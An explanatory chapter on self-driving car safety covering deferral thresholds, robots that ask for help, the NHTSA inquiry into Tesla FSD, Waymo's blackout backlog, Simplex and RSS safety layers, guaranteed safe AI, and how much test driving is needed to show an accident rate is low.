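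A moving car has no equivalent of "I don't know", because whatever it does in the next second, including braking, carries its own risk. The team therefore has to compare all the options, adding a penalty for delay to the risk of each. Here are invented figures for the car behind the van, when its calibrated confidence in passing safely is 0.998 and the penalty for a driving error is 1,000.

| Option | Cost of delay | Chance of an error | Expected total |
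|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the van now | 0 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| Slow down and wait behind it | 1 | 0.0002 | 1.2 |
| Wait and ask a remote operator | 3 | 0.0001 | 3.1 |
| Stop abruptly in a fast lane | 2 | 0.004 | 6.0 |

Waiting is the best choice. But if the only alternative to passing were an abrupt stop in fast traffic, the threshold for passing would drop from 0.999 to 1 − 6/1,000 = 0.994, and 0.998 would be high enough to make passing the better choice.

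Stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using FSD/Autopilot* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla Model 3 that was stationary in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida before a crash that killed its driver. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but state troopers could not say why the car had stopped, so the case doesn't establish that the software chose to stop.

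A minimal risk manoeuvre is the planned response to a situation the car can't handle. In rough order of preference, the car can slow down and leave more room, pull into a lay-by or onto the hard shoulder, stop at the kerb, or stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. The available options change from second to second. There may be nowhere to pull over in a tunnel, so the car should defer before it enters.

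Handing control to a person in the car takes time, because the person has to look up, understand the scene and act. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 306 metres in that time. The car must therefore base a request for the driver to take over on the model's confidence about the road ten seconds ahead. If the model's confidence drops only two seconds before a failure, the warning comes too late, even if that confidence is well calibrated.

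Slowing down often works better than asking a person to take over, for example in fog. Suppose the example car can recognise a stationary vehicle in fog from only 80 metres away. At 110 kilometres per hour it covers that distance in 2.6 seconds, so nobody could take over in time. If the car needs one second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop within 80 metres from about 78 kilometres per hour. If it slows to that speed as soon as it detects the fog, it can stop in time without anyone's help.

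### KnowNo, a robot that asks when several options remain

Robots that work at a table or a kitchen counter can usually afford to wait, so researchers developed rules for asking there first. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. One of their examples is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

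1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. Conformal prediction, with a cut-off from 400 labelled scenarios, keeps every option whose probability is high enough.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

If the person always chooses correctly, the robot picks a wrong step only when the right option is missing from the set, so the conformal guarantee on the set also applies to the task. With a target of 85%, the robot completes at least 85% of new tasks from the same distribution. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off strictly enough for this to hold with 99% probability over the choice of the 400 scenarios.

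The method must be modified for tasks with several steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat a whole sequence as one case and score it by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. A cut-off that admits that step also admits the other correct steps, so the guarantee covers the complete task.

The KnowNo paper compares KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, most likely first, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. The researchers tuned that total until the simpler method planned correctly as often as KnowNo in simulation. The table gives results on physical robots. The target was 75% for sorting food according to a person's partly unknown tastes, and 85% for the kitchen tasks.

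| | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0 |

KnowNo planned as well as the simpler method while asking fewer questions, but it still needed help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. Ren and colleagues deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less often.

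The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the agent asks for help more often. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen scenarios, without running the physical robot, 87% of plans were still correct, but the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86%.

In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks although 87% of its plans were correct. The guarantee assumes that the arm can carry out the plan, that the text given to the model lists every relevant object, and that the person answers correctly. A car that fails to detect a cyclist violates the second assumption, so none of the options would take her into account.

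KnowNo also does not account for how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.80 and the metal one 0.12, and the cut-off is 0.15. Only the plastic bowl passes the cut-off, so the robot acts without asking. If a wrong choice can start a fire that is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, minimising expected loss requires a confidence of 0.999, and the robot should ask. An engineer could set a separate target for dangerous tasks, but would need enough labelled scenarios of those tasks.

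### Choosing between a question and a correction

Asking a question helps when the instruction is unclear, but not when the robot understands it and lacks the skill to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a third option, in which the robot asks a person to take the controls and show it what to do.

The robot samples ten possible movements from its control model. A network called a world model predicts the camera images that would follow each movement, and a vision-language model describes each predicted result in a sentence, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". A second vision-language model, the verifier, then gives a probability to each distinct description and to "none of the above". Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of these options.

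| What the set contains | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| Several options | Asks a question, then checks the movements again |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks a person to correct its movement |

The method draws its options from movements the robot can attempt, so it drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. It also aims for a set that contains every correct option, so that the robot doesn't guess which of two acceptable results the person wanted.

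The verifier tends to be overconfident when all ten movements lead to the same result. Suppose the instruction is to put the block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten movements end in the right-hand hole. The verifier readily chooses that hole and overlooks left-handed people. Yuan and colleagues therefore first have it list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning θ, and then judge the options separately under each one:

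P(option) = Σ_θ P(option | θ) × P(θ | instruction).

In an invented example, a person is right-handed with probability 0.9 and left-handed with probability 0.1. If "none of the above" has probability 0.05 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, its total probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. This is above a cut-off of 0.10, so "none of the above" stays in the set with the right-hand hole, and the robot asks.

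Prompting the verifier to reason step by step worked much worse. The verifier flagged ambiguity nearly everywhere, and in some versions the robot asked a question almost every time. A robot that asks this often can meet its coverage target, but it leaves nearly every decision to the person.

The researchers calibrated the method on 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. They tested it on a simulated task (placing a nut on a peg) and on two tasks with a physical arm (putting a cup in a bin and inserting a block into a hole). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first for clear instructions and then for ambiguous ones.

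| | Nut: clear / ambiguous | Cup: clear / ambiguous | Block: clear / ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control model alone | 45 / 25 | 35 / 35 | 30 / 30 |
| With an uncalibrated verifier | 65 / 25 | 80 / 50 | 65 / 40 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 60 / 55 | 85 / 65 | 70 / 55 |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 70 / 65 | 90 / 80 | 75 / 70 |

Calibrating the agent and letting it ask questions made little difference with clear instructions, but helped in all three tasks when the instruction was ambiguous. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a 15-point gain is three more successes. Across the 60 ambiguous trials, success rose from 38% to 58%, with a standard error of about 9 points on the difference. This is reasonable evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show precisely how large the benefit is.

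The guarantee from Yuan and colleagues concerns whether the set contains the correct options, and a justified request for help counts in its favour. The success rates count only tasks that the robot completed, so they do not measure this directly, although the researchers take the final average of 85% on the cup task as support for the guarantee. The final averages on the other two tasks were 67.5% and 72.5%. The researchers attribute these lower rates to the world model, which has difficulty predicting precise contact between objects. The guarantee assumes that the world model's predictions and the written descriptions are correct.

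The method also needed less human effort than two alternatives. On the cup task, a person had to act in 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control model disagreed. In simulation, the figures were 5.8%, 20% and 27%. Counting each question as a single time step favours the new method, but leaving out the effort of watching the robot continuously favours the alternative with a human supervisor.

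The example car could use the same three-way choice for requests that leave it time to decide. If the passenger says "drop me at the entrance" and the building has two, the car should ask which one. If every sampled path to the entrance is blocked, repeating the request won't help, and the car needs a remote operator or another place to stop. The method is too slow for the moment when the cyclist swerves, because several large models have to imagine and describe ten outcomes first. It suits a cup because the cup stays still in the meantime. Once the car has learned from corrections, its choice of paths changes, so the team has to calibrate again, as Yuan and colleagues do after each round of learning.

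### Tesla and the warning that came too late

A US investigation of Tesla concerns what happens when a car fails to alert its driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD relies on cameras alone, and its software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver.

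The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024, after four crash reports, to assess whether Tesla's FSD detects reduced visibility and responds appropriately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, as of 18 March 2026. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

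Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. NHTSA believes gaps in how Tesla labelled its data could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

These findings fit those of Mammen and colleagues, who found that artificial glare made one vision-language model less accurate but no less confident. NHTSA has not published FSD's confidence values, so nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the same thing happened in these crashes. A confidence threshold can't trigger a warning if the conditions that cause the errors leave confidence high. A separate measure of image quality, such as how far ahead the camera can resolve lane markings, could still detect the problem.

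In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for the numbers an engineer would need to judge the warning rule. These included the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and the times from an obstruction first appearing to its detection, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to the system switching off. The request also covered counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking. The reply was due on 12 August.

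False alarms are harmful because drivers learn to ignore a car that warns them constantly. In its letter, the agency describes a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and asks why. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to miss a real warning.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that it covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The article also describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla drove through a motorway closure and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active,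 and nothing so far links the crash to poor visibility. If his account is right, no warning rule would have been enough by itself, because the car would have been relying on a sleeping driver. A car that uses its driver as the fallback also has to detect whether the driver is available.

### San Francisco's dark traffic signals

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused the opposite problem. It switched off traffic signals across much of the city while Waymo's driverless cars were in service. In its account of the outage, Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its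 service. It said it would adapt them to its larger fleet and give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

It was sensible for one car to ask about an unlit signal, because such signals are unusual, a mistake at a junction can injure people, and an answer normally takes little time. The same rule fails when all the cars in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 follow it together.

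On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every ten hours, so the fleet sends 100 requests an hour. Each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so five operators can handle 600 an hour. The operators are idle most of the time, and cars hardly ever wait.

During a power cut, each moving car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks an operator for help at one in four of them, or three times an hour. The fleet of 1,000 cars therefore sends 3,000 requests an hour at first, but the operators can answer only 600. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 800 cars are standing at junctions and the 200 still moving send 600 requests an hour. Each car that asks then waits 80 minutes for an answer.

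The team would not see this coming from the average. If the fleet runs around the clock, it sends 876,000 requests in an ordinary year. An eight-hour power cut would add at most 24,000, or less than 3%, so the operators' capacity would still look generous in the annual figures. Extra capacity only protects against a busy hour if the cars' requests are independent, so that when one car meets a difficult junction, many others don't. Requests are not independent during a power cut, because it makes all the junctions difficult at once.

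A queue also raises the cost of deferring. The threshold of 0.999 assumed that asking costs 1 and an error costs 1,000. If that 1 stood for a 30-second wait, and the cost grows in proportion to the delay, an 80-minute wait costs 160. The formula then gives a threshold of 1 − 160/1,000 = 0.84, and a car at that threshold would make an error at about one junction in six, which is unacceptable. The calculation is right for these costs, so the remedy is to prevent the queue rather than let the threshold fall.

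When a power cut causes many cars to request help at once, one answer can deal with most of the requests. An operator can confirm that the power is out in a district and instruct every car there to treat dark signals as four-way stops. The control centre can also send cars around the area, or have those without passengers park before they reach a junction. Each car needs a default for when no answer comes within, say, 30 seconds, such as pulling over at the kerb before it blocks the junction. The default matters even more if the power cut also takes down the mobile network and the requests never arrive.

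Giving the whole fleet the same instruction also spreads any mistake in it. If the four-way-stop rule is unsafe at junctions with tram tracks, for example, cars will repeat the mistake all over the district within minutes. The operator should therefore limit the instruction to the kinds of junction where the team has tested it, and handle the rest through individual requests. The team should also staff for the worst hour it can simulate, and the simulations should cover city-wide fog, snow and road closures as well as power cuts.

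## Adding an independent safety check on the model's actions

A safety layer is a separate component that checks every action the model proposes and can replace it, regardless of the model's stated confidence. In principle, it can stop a car when the model is wrong but highly confident, which a rule that defers based on the model's confidence can't do.

### One component proposes and another checks

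Engineers call the classic version of this arrangement Simplex. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller, which takes over when conditions become unsafe. In the example car, the large model would be the high-performance controller. Each time it proposes a path, the safety layer uses positions and speeds to calculate whether the car could still avoid a collision. The car follows the path if it could; otherwise the baseline controller takes over, and it may only be able to brake within the lane.

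The large model is better at unusual scenes, but nobody can prove how its billions of weights will behave in all of them. The check can be much simpler, because judging a path is easier than finding one. The car has to guess what the cyclist intends in order to find a good path past the van, but it can reject a bad path based on her position, how far she could move in the next few seconds, and the limits of its own brakes. Engineers can write such a check as a few formulas and prove what follows from them.

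If the proof holds for any path the model might propose, a path with a stated confidence of 0.999 gets the same check as one with 0.5, and miscalibration in the planner can't cause a collision by itself. This matters most for rare events. If the model proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 manoeuvres, the check misses a danger once in 10,000, and these failures are independent, they happen together once in 10 million manoeuvres. That is close to the car's target of one collision in 12 million.

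### A formula for the following distance

The best-known rules for such a check are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care and expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: a car must not hit another from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

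The first rule requires a minimum gap to the car ahead. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind is still accelerating and takes a moment to respond. The minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at B at most.

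Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared.

| Stage | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before it brakes | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Rear car, braking from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.125 m |
| Front car, braking from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25 m |
| Minimum gap | 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 | 40.375 m |

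The car therefore has to stay about 40.4 metres behind, or two seconds at this speed. While the gap is larger, the check does not restrict the model's driving. Once the gap becomes too small, the car may accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared for half a second. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off again until the gap is safe.

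Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the car ahead. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe. At that moment the gap equals the minimum safe distance, which is defined to be just enough to avoid a collision in the worst case. The response then restores a safe gap or stops the car. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the proof covers the whole trip.

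In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later team formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with both continuous motion and discrete decisions. They proved that the rules prevent collisions in the direction of travel. They also translated the verified model into code in a way that preserves the proof. This addresses a common weakness of such work, which is that a programmer can introduce an error when turning a correct formula into software.

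RSS separately calculates the acceleration that each road user around the car permits, then applies the lowest. The calculation stays fast because the definitions never require the car to brake for one vehicle and accelerate for another.

### What the rule assumes

The guarantee is only that the car won't cause an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent the cars beside it from swerving into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the only way to rule out such a collision is to stay in the car park. They also show that no accidents would happen if every road user followed the rules and kept within the assumed limits.

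The rule's safety depends heavily on those limits. If the car ahead brakes at 10 instead of 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A car following at exactly the minimum gap then has 5 metres too little room to stop and hits it at about 23 kilometres per hour. The rule also assumes that the following car can brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. If a wet road reduces that to 3, the gap has to be 58.75 metres. The basic version of the proof also assumes that the car ahead doesn't reverse.

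More cautious assumptions make the car safer but less useful. If engineers assume that the car ahead can brake infinitely hard, the last term of the formula disappears and the gap grows to 65.4 metres, as if the car ahead were standing still. Traffic could not flow normally at such distances, and other drivers would keep moving into the gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because they determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

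### When the check misses the car ahead

The formula needs the gap and both speeds. If perception misses the car ahead, the check has nothing to apply the formula to and approves a path straight into that car. The proof is still correct but doesn't apply in this case. A smaller error can also be dangerous. If the car measures the speed of the vehicle ahead as 22 metres per second when it is 20, it calculates a minimum gap of 35.1 metres, which is more than 5 metres too short.

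Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from planning errors. They propose to test sensing on large sets of recordings with known object positions, and to have at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. Engineers then no longer have to trust the planner's confidence in its path, but they still need the detector's confidence in what is on the road to be well calibrated. A cautious check would use the low end of the estimated range for the gap and for the speed of the car ahead. If a range that should contain the true gap 99.9% of the time contains it only 99% of the time, the check relies on a wrong range ten times as often as the engineers planned.

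A safety check that relies on the main model's list of objects will miss every object the model missed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested a safety layer that does not use this list in a driving simulator. The researchers injected a fault that hid an obstacle in the car's lane from the learned driver. The learned driver alone crashed in every run, while the versions with a safety layer braked in time because the fault did not hide the obstacle from that layer. None of these versions completed the route, partly because the test ended each run once emergency braking had stopped the car.

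Separate software isn't enough if both components fail in the same conditions. Suppose the example car meets strong glare in one manoeuvre in 1,000. In glare, the model proposes a dangerous path one time in ten, and the check, which uses the same cameras, independently misses the danger one time in ten. In all other conditions, the check never misses. Its average miss rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the two failures now coincide in 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 of manoeuvres, or one in 100,000, which is 100 times the rate calculated earlier. Giving the check a different kind of sensor reduces this overlap. Waymo notes, for example, that radar can detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

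### What Waymo and NVIDIA run beside their models

In August 2026, Waymo described its onboard validation layer, which checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as what Waymo calls a "hard backstop".

This resembles Simplex, except that Waymo describes the layer itself as AI-based, with techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned check may recognise dangers that no formula covers, such as a police officer waving traffic back. But engineers can't prove its behaviour as they can prove the following-distance rule, so they have to measure how often it fails. Waymo's description doesn't separate the fixed rules from the learned parts or give the share of paths that the layer rejects, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how much safety the layer adds.

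NVIDIA also combines its model with other software, including the classical perception and planning in the Alpamayo Stack. Bolt (2026) mentions NVIDIA's Halos safety technology in its announcement of the Madrid programme, but does not explain what happens when the reasoning model and the classical planner disagree, which is the main thing an engineer would need to know. If the classical planner can always overrule the model, the arrangement is close to Simplex. If another learned component chooses between them, its errors also affect safety. In the Mercedes-Benz cars, the supervising driver remains the last check.

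### What vetoes cost in progress

A safety check that only rejects paths will often leave the car stopped. *AutoAgent0* (2026) measured this in a simulator, on routes with unusual events such as animals on the road. The study added one component at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner that does not use language. The check scores each path for collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress, and rejects those below a threshold.

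| | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better perception for the check | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule-based check prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions but lowered the success rate by 3.4 points, because the car could only fall back on cautious driving when the check rejected a path. Better perception then improved both figures by revealing road users that the check had missed and removing false detections that had stopped the car unnecessarily. For recovery planning, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as reversing or going round an obstacle, which the same check must approve. This raised success by another 9.4 points but nearly tripled the collisions, since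 a car that moves past an obstacle can hit something that a stationary car would not. Choosing a recovery manoeuvre also takes seconds, which is too long in an emergency.

The same study compared other safety layers on 160 routes. A version of RSS lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, or about 13 fewer successful routes. A monitor that slowed the car when the planner's scores showed uncertainty lowered it to 46.3%, the worst result of the seven runtime methods tested. This is a reason not to use a planner's unadjusted scores as a safety signal. The researchers drove each route only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

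Safety and progress don't always conflict. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that adding a layer that refines paths reduced the collisions of a planner called VAD from 117 to 97 over 220 routes, while the average share of the route completed rose by 15.8 points. On 36 of those routes, the researchers removed parts of the layer in turn. Removing its geometric collision test raised collisions from 10 to 17 and hardly changed the distance driven. Removing the term that rewards progress reduced collisions to 2, but the car moved forward much less.

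*GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement with no apparent trade-off for language-based driving models. Its safety layer converts the camera image into simple statements, such as "a bicycle is approaching in front", and applies rules about which actions are allowed in that situation. It also uses the previous four time steps to anticipate dangers. If the model's action breaks a rule, the layer adds a warning to the prompt and asks the same model again.

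They tested three models on recorded accident cases. On average, the accident rate fell by 32 percentage points, to about 37%, and the score for task performance rose by 6.85%. In a driving simulator, they report a 45.6% improvement in success rate. The models did not drive in the recorded cases, so GPT-4o judged whether their answers would have led to accidents. A second judge, Qwen-3, found a similar improvement but often gave different accident rates. For one model without the layer, GPT-4o put the rate at 64% and Qwen-3 put it at 81%. The layer influences the model's answer but does not override it, so it offers no guarantee like that of RSS.

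*Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result from a check that could act directly on the controls. The researchers point out that rules about distance and speed can't detect a car that turns left after an instruction to turn right, because it may still keep a safe distance. They therefore added a Simplex-style monitor to LMDrive, a language-based driver, to catch these conflicts of direction. The monitor found none on 16 simulated routes, but it lowered the driving score when the researchers also gave LMDrive better descriptions of the scene. This happened because it kept the controls within fixed limits at all times, which cut short some evasive manoeuvres. Engineers should therefore test what a safety layer does when it isn't supposed to intervene, as well as when it is.

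A veto that uses one limit everywhere can also be too strict. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 on 15,968 combinations of a driving clip and a sensor disturbance. With a 15% limit on path error, the safe disturbance strength across all scenes was 50 on their scale, but in some types of scene the model tolerated 70, the strongest they tried. A car that stopped at 50 everywhere would stop needlessly in those scenes. They recommend setting a limit for each type of scene and measuring how bad the errors become beyond it.

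### Why language has no equal check

There is no formula for a harmful answer like the one for following distance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, using the example of specifying a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed model of both. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

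A filter on answers is therefore usually another learned model that makes errors. Suppose the example car gives a million answers about doors, seat belts and stepping into the road, and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter blocks 95% of the dangerous answers and 1% of the harmless ones. Five dangerous answers still reach passengers, which exceeds the team's limit of one in a million. The filter also blocks 9,999 harmless answers. A stricter threshold would let fewer dangerous answers through but block more harmless ones. A filter built on the assistant's base model may also miss the same dangers the assistant misses.

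Instructions from the passenger raise the same problem. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that older driving systems sent every navigation command through a rule-based planner, which checked it against traffic lights and pedestrians before the car acted. End-to-end models dropped that step just as they began to accept free-form instructions, some of which are unsafe. The paper's model first outputs a label for whether it will follow the instruction, follow it cautiously or override it, and then outputs the action. On 150 simulated routes with unsafe instructions, it had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the best version of an earlier model. This is a useful improvement, but a learned label can't guarantee that the car will refuse an unsafe instruction.

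A test of such a model has to include safe instructions as well as unsafe ones, because otherwise a car that ignores its passenger would appear safest. The earlier model failed this part of the test, completing none of the requested lane changes.

The team can sometimes check the physical result of an answer instead of its words. The example car could keep the door latched while its sensors detect anything approaching, whatever the model has told the passenger. The rule for the latch depends only on positions and speeds, so engineers can analyse it the way they analyse a safe following distance. They can't add this kind of check when the passenger asks how much of a medicine to take.

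### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend provable safety far beyond driving. They argue that testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out. OpenAI, for instance, evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, combines three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
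- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that people can audit.

RSS is a small example. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking, its specification is that the car must not hit the one ahead, and a proof checker can act as the verifier. The AI system can be opaque because the verifier can check each output without an account of how the network produced it.

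Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible world models, from none to models that engineers have formally derived from the laws of physics. They also grade specifications, up to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are near the middle of that scale. An ordinary-language rule that another AI system interprets, as in many chatbot filters, is near the bottom, and they don't think it provides strong assurance.

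They consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, and give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct but may be weak. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, the example car would be guaranteed only a 96.5% chance of staying safe for an hour. Limiting the chance of failure to 10⁻⁷ per hour would require an ε of about 3 in a trillion, and nobody knows how to establish that for a city street.

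Their second reply is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must itself be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the advanced systems that worry them most, but much less so for a car, which can kill someone without any plan, simply by failing to detect her.

The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer can then check them, for example by measuring whether cars ever brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a proof covers only what is in the model, so it can miss a danger that a road test might reveal.

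Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of actions people might take, without assigning probabilities, and proving safety for all of them. RSS does this when it assumes the car ahead could brake at any rate up to a limit. The method works well when the set is small, but a pedestrian could step into the road at almost any moment. If the proof has to allow for that everywhere, the car may have to drive at walking pace beside a busy pavement.

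For concepts that resist formal definition, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or letting a neural network decide whether a term such as "harm" applies. With the second option, the proof is only as reliable as the network's classification, which is the kind of dependence the verifier was meant to avoid. They also accept that one system may need strict models of its machinery and looser models of its dealings with people. A generalist agent would need both. The example car's team could use equations to prove that the car keeps a safe following distance, but would have to estimate the error rates of its object detection and its answers from data.

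## Showing that the accident rate is low enough, and repeating the proof after updates

The example team also has to measure how often the whole car crashes. Its target is one collision per million kilometres, so it needs to know how far the car must drive to show that it meets this target.

### The rule of three

Suppose collisions happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of having none in n kilometres is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%:

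e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

To show that it meets its target, the example car has to drive 3 million kilometres without a collision. If its true collision rate were above the target, it would have at least one collision over that distance more than 95% of the time. For the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would need to drive 30 million hours without a death.

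A good car can easily fail this test. A car whose true collision rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million kilometres without a collision. At a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. After one collision, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 4.74/n, so the same claim takes 4.74 million kilometres. The team has to set its test plan in advance, because extending the test after every collision gives a bad car extra chances to pass.

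*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, where the death rate with human drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The report also calculated the distances for harder questions and more common events.

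| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the second row is much larger because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events. With the figure in the last row, a car that is truly 20% better has an 80% chance of passing.

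Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone before release. This is still true for deaths, although fleets have grown. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Waymo's latest safety report covers 50 million more miles than the previous one, whose data ended three months earlier. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 17 months, but driving 11 billion would take 55 years.

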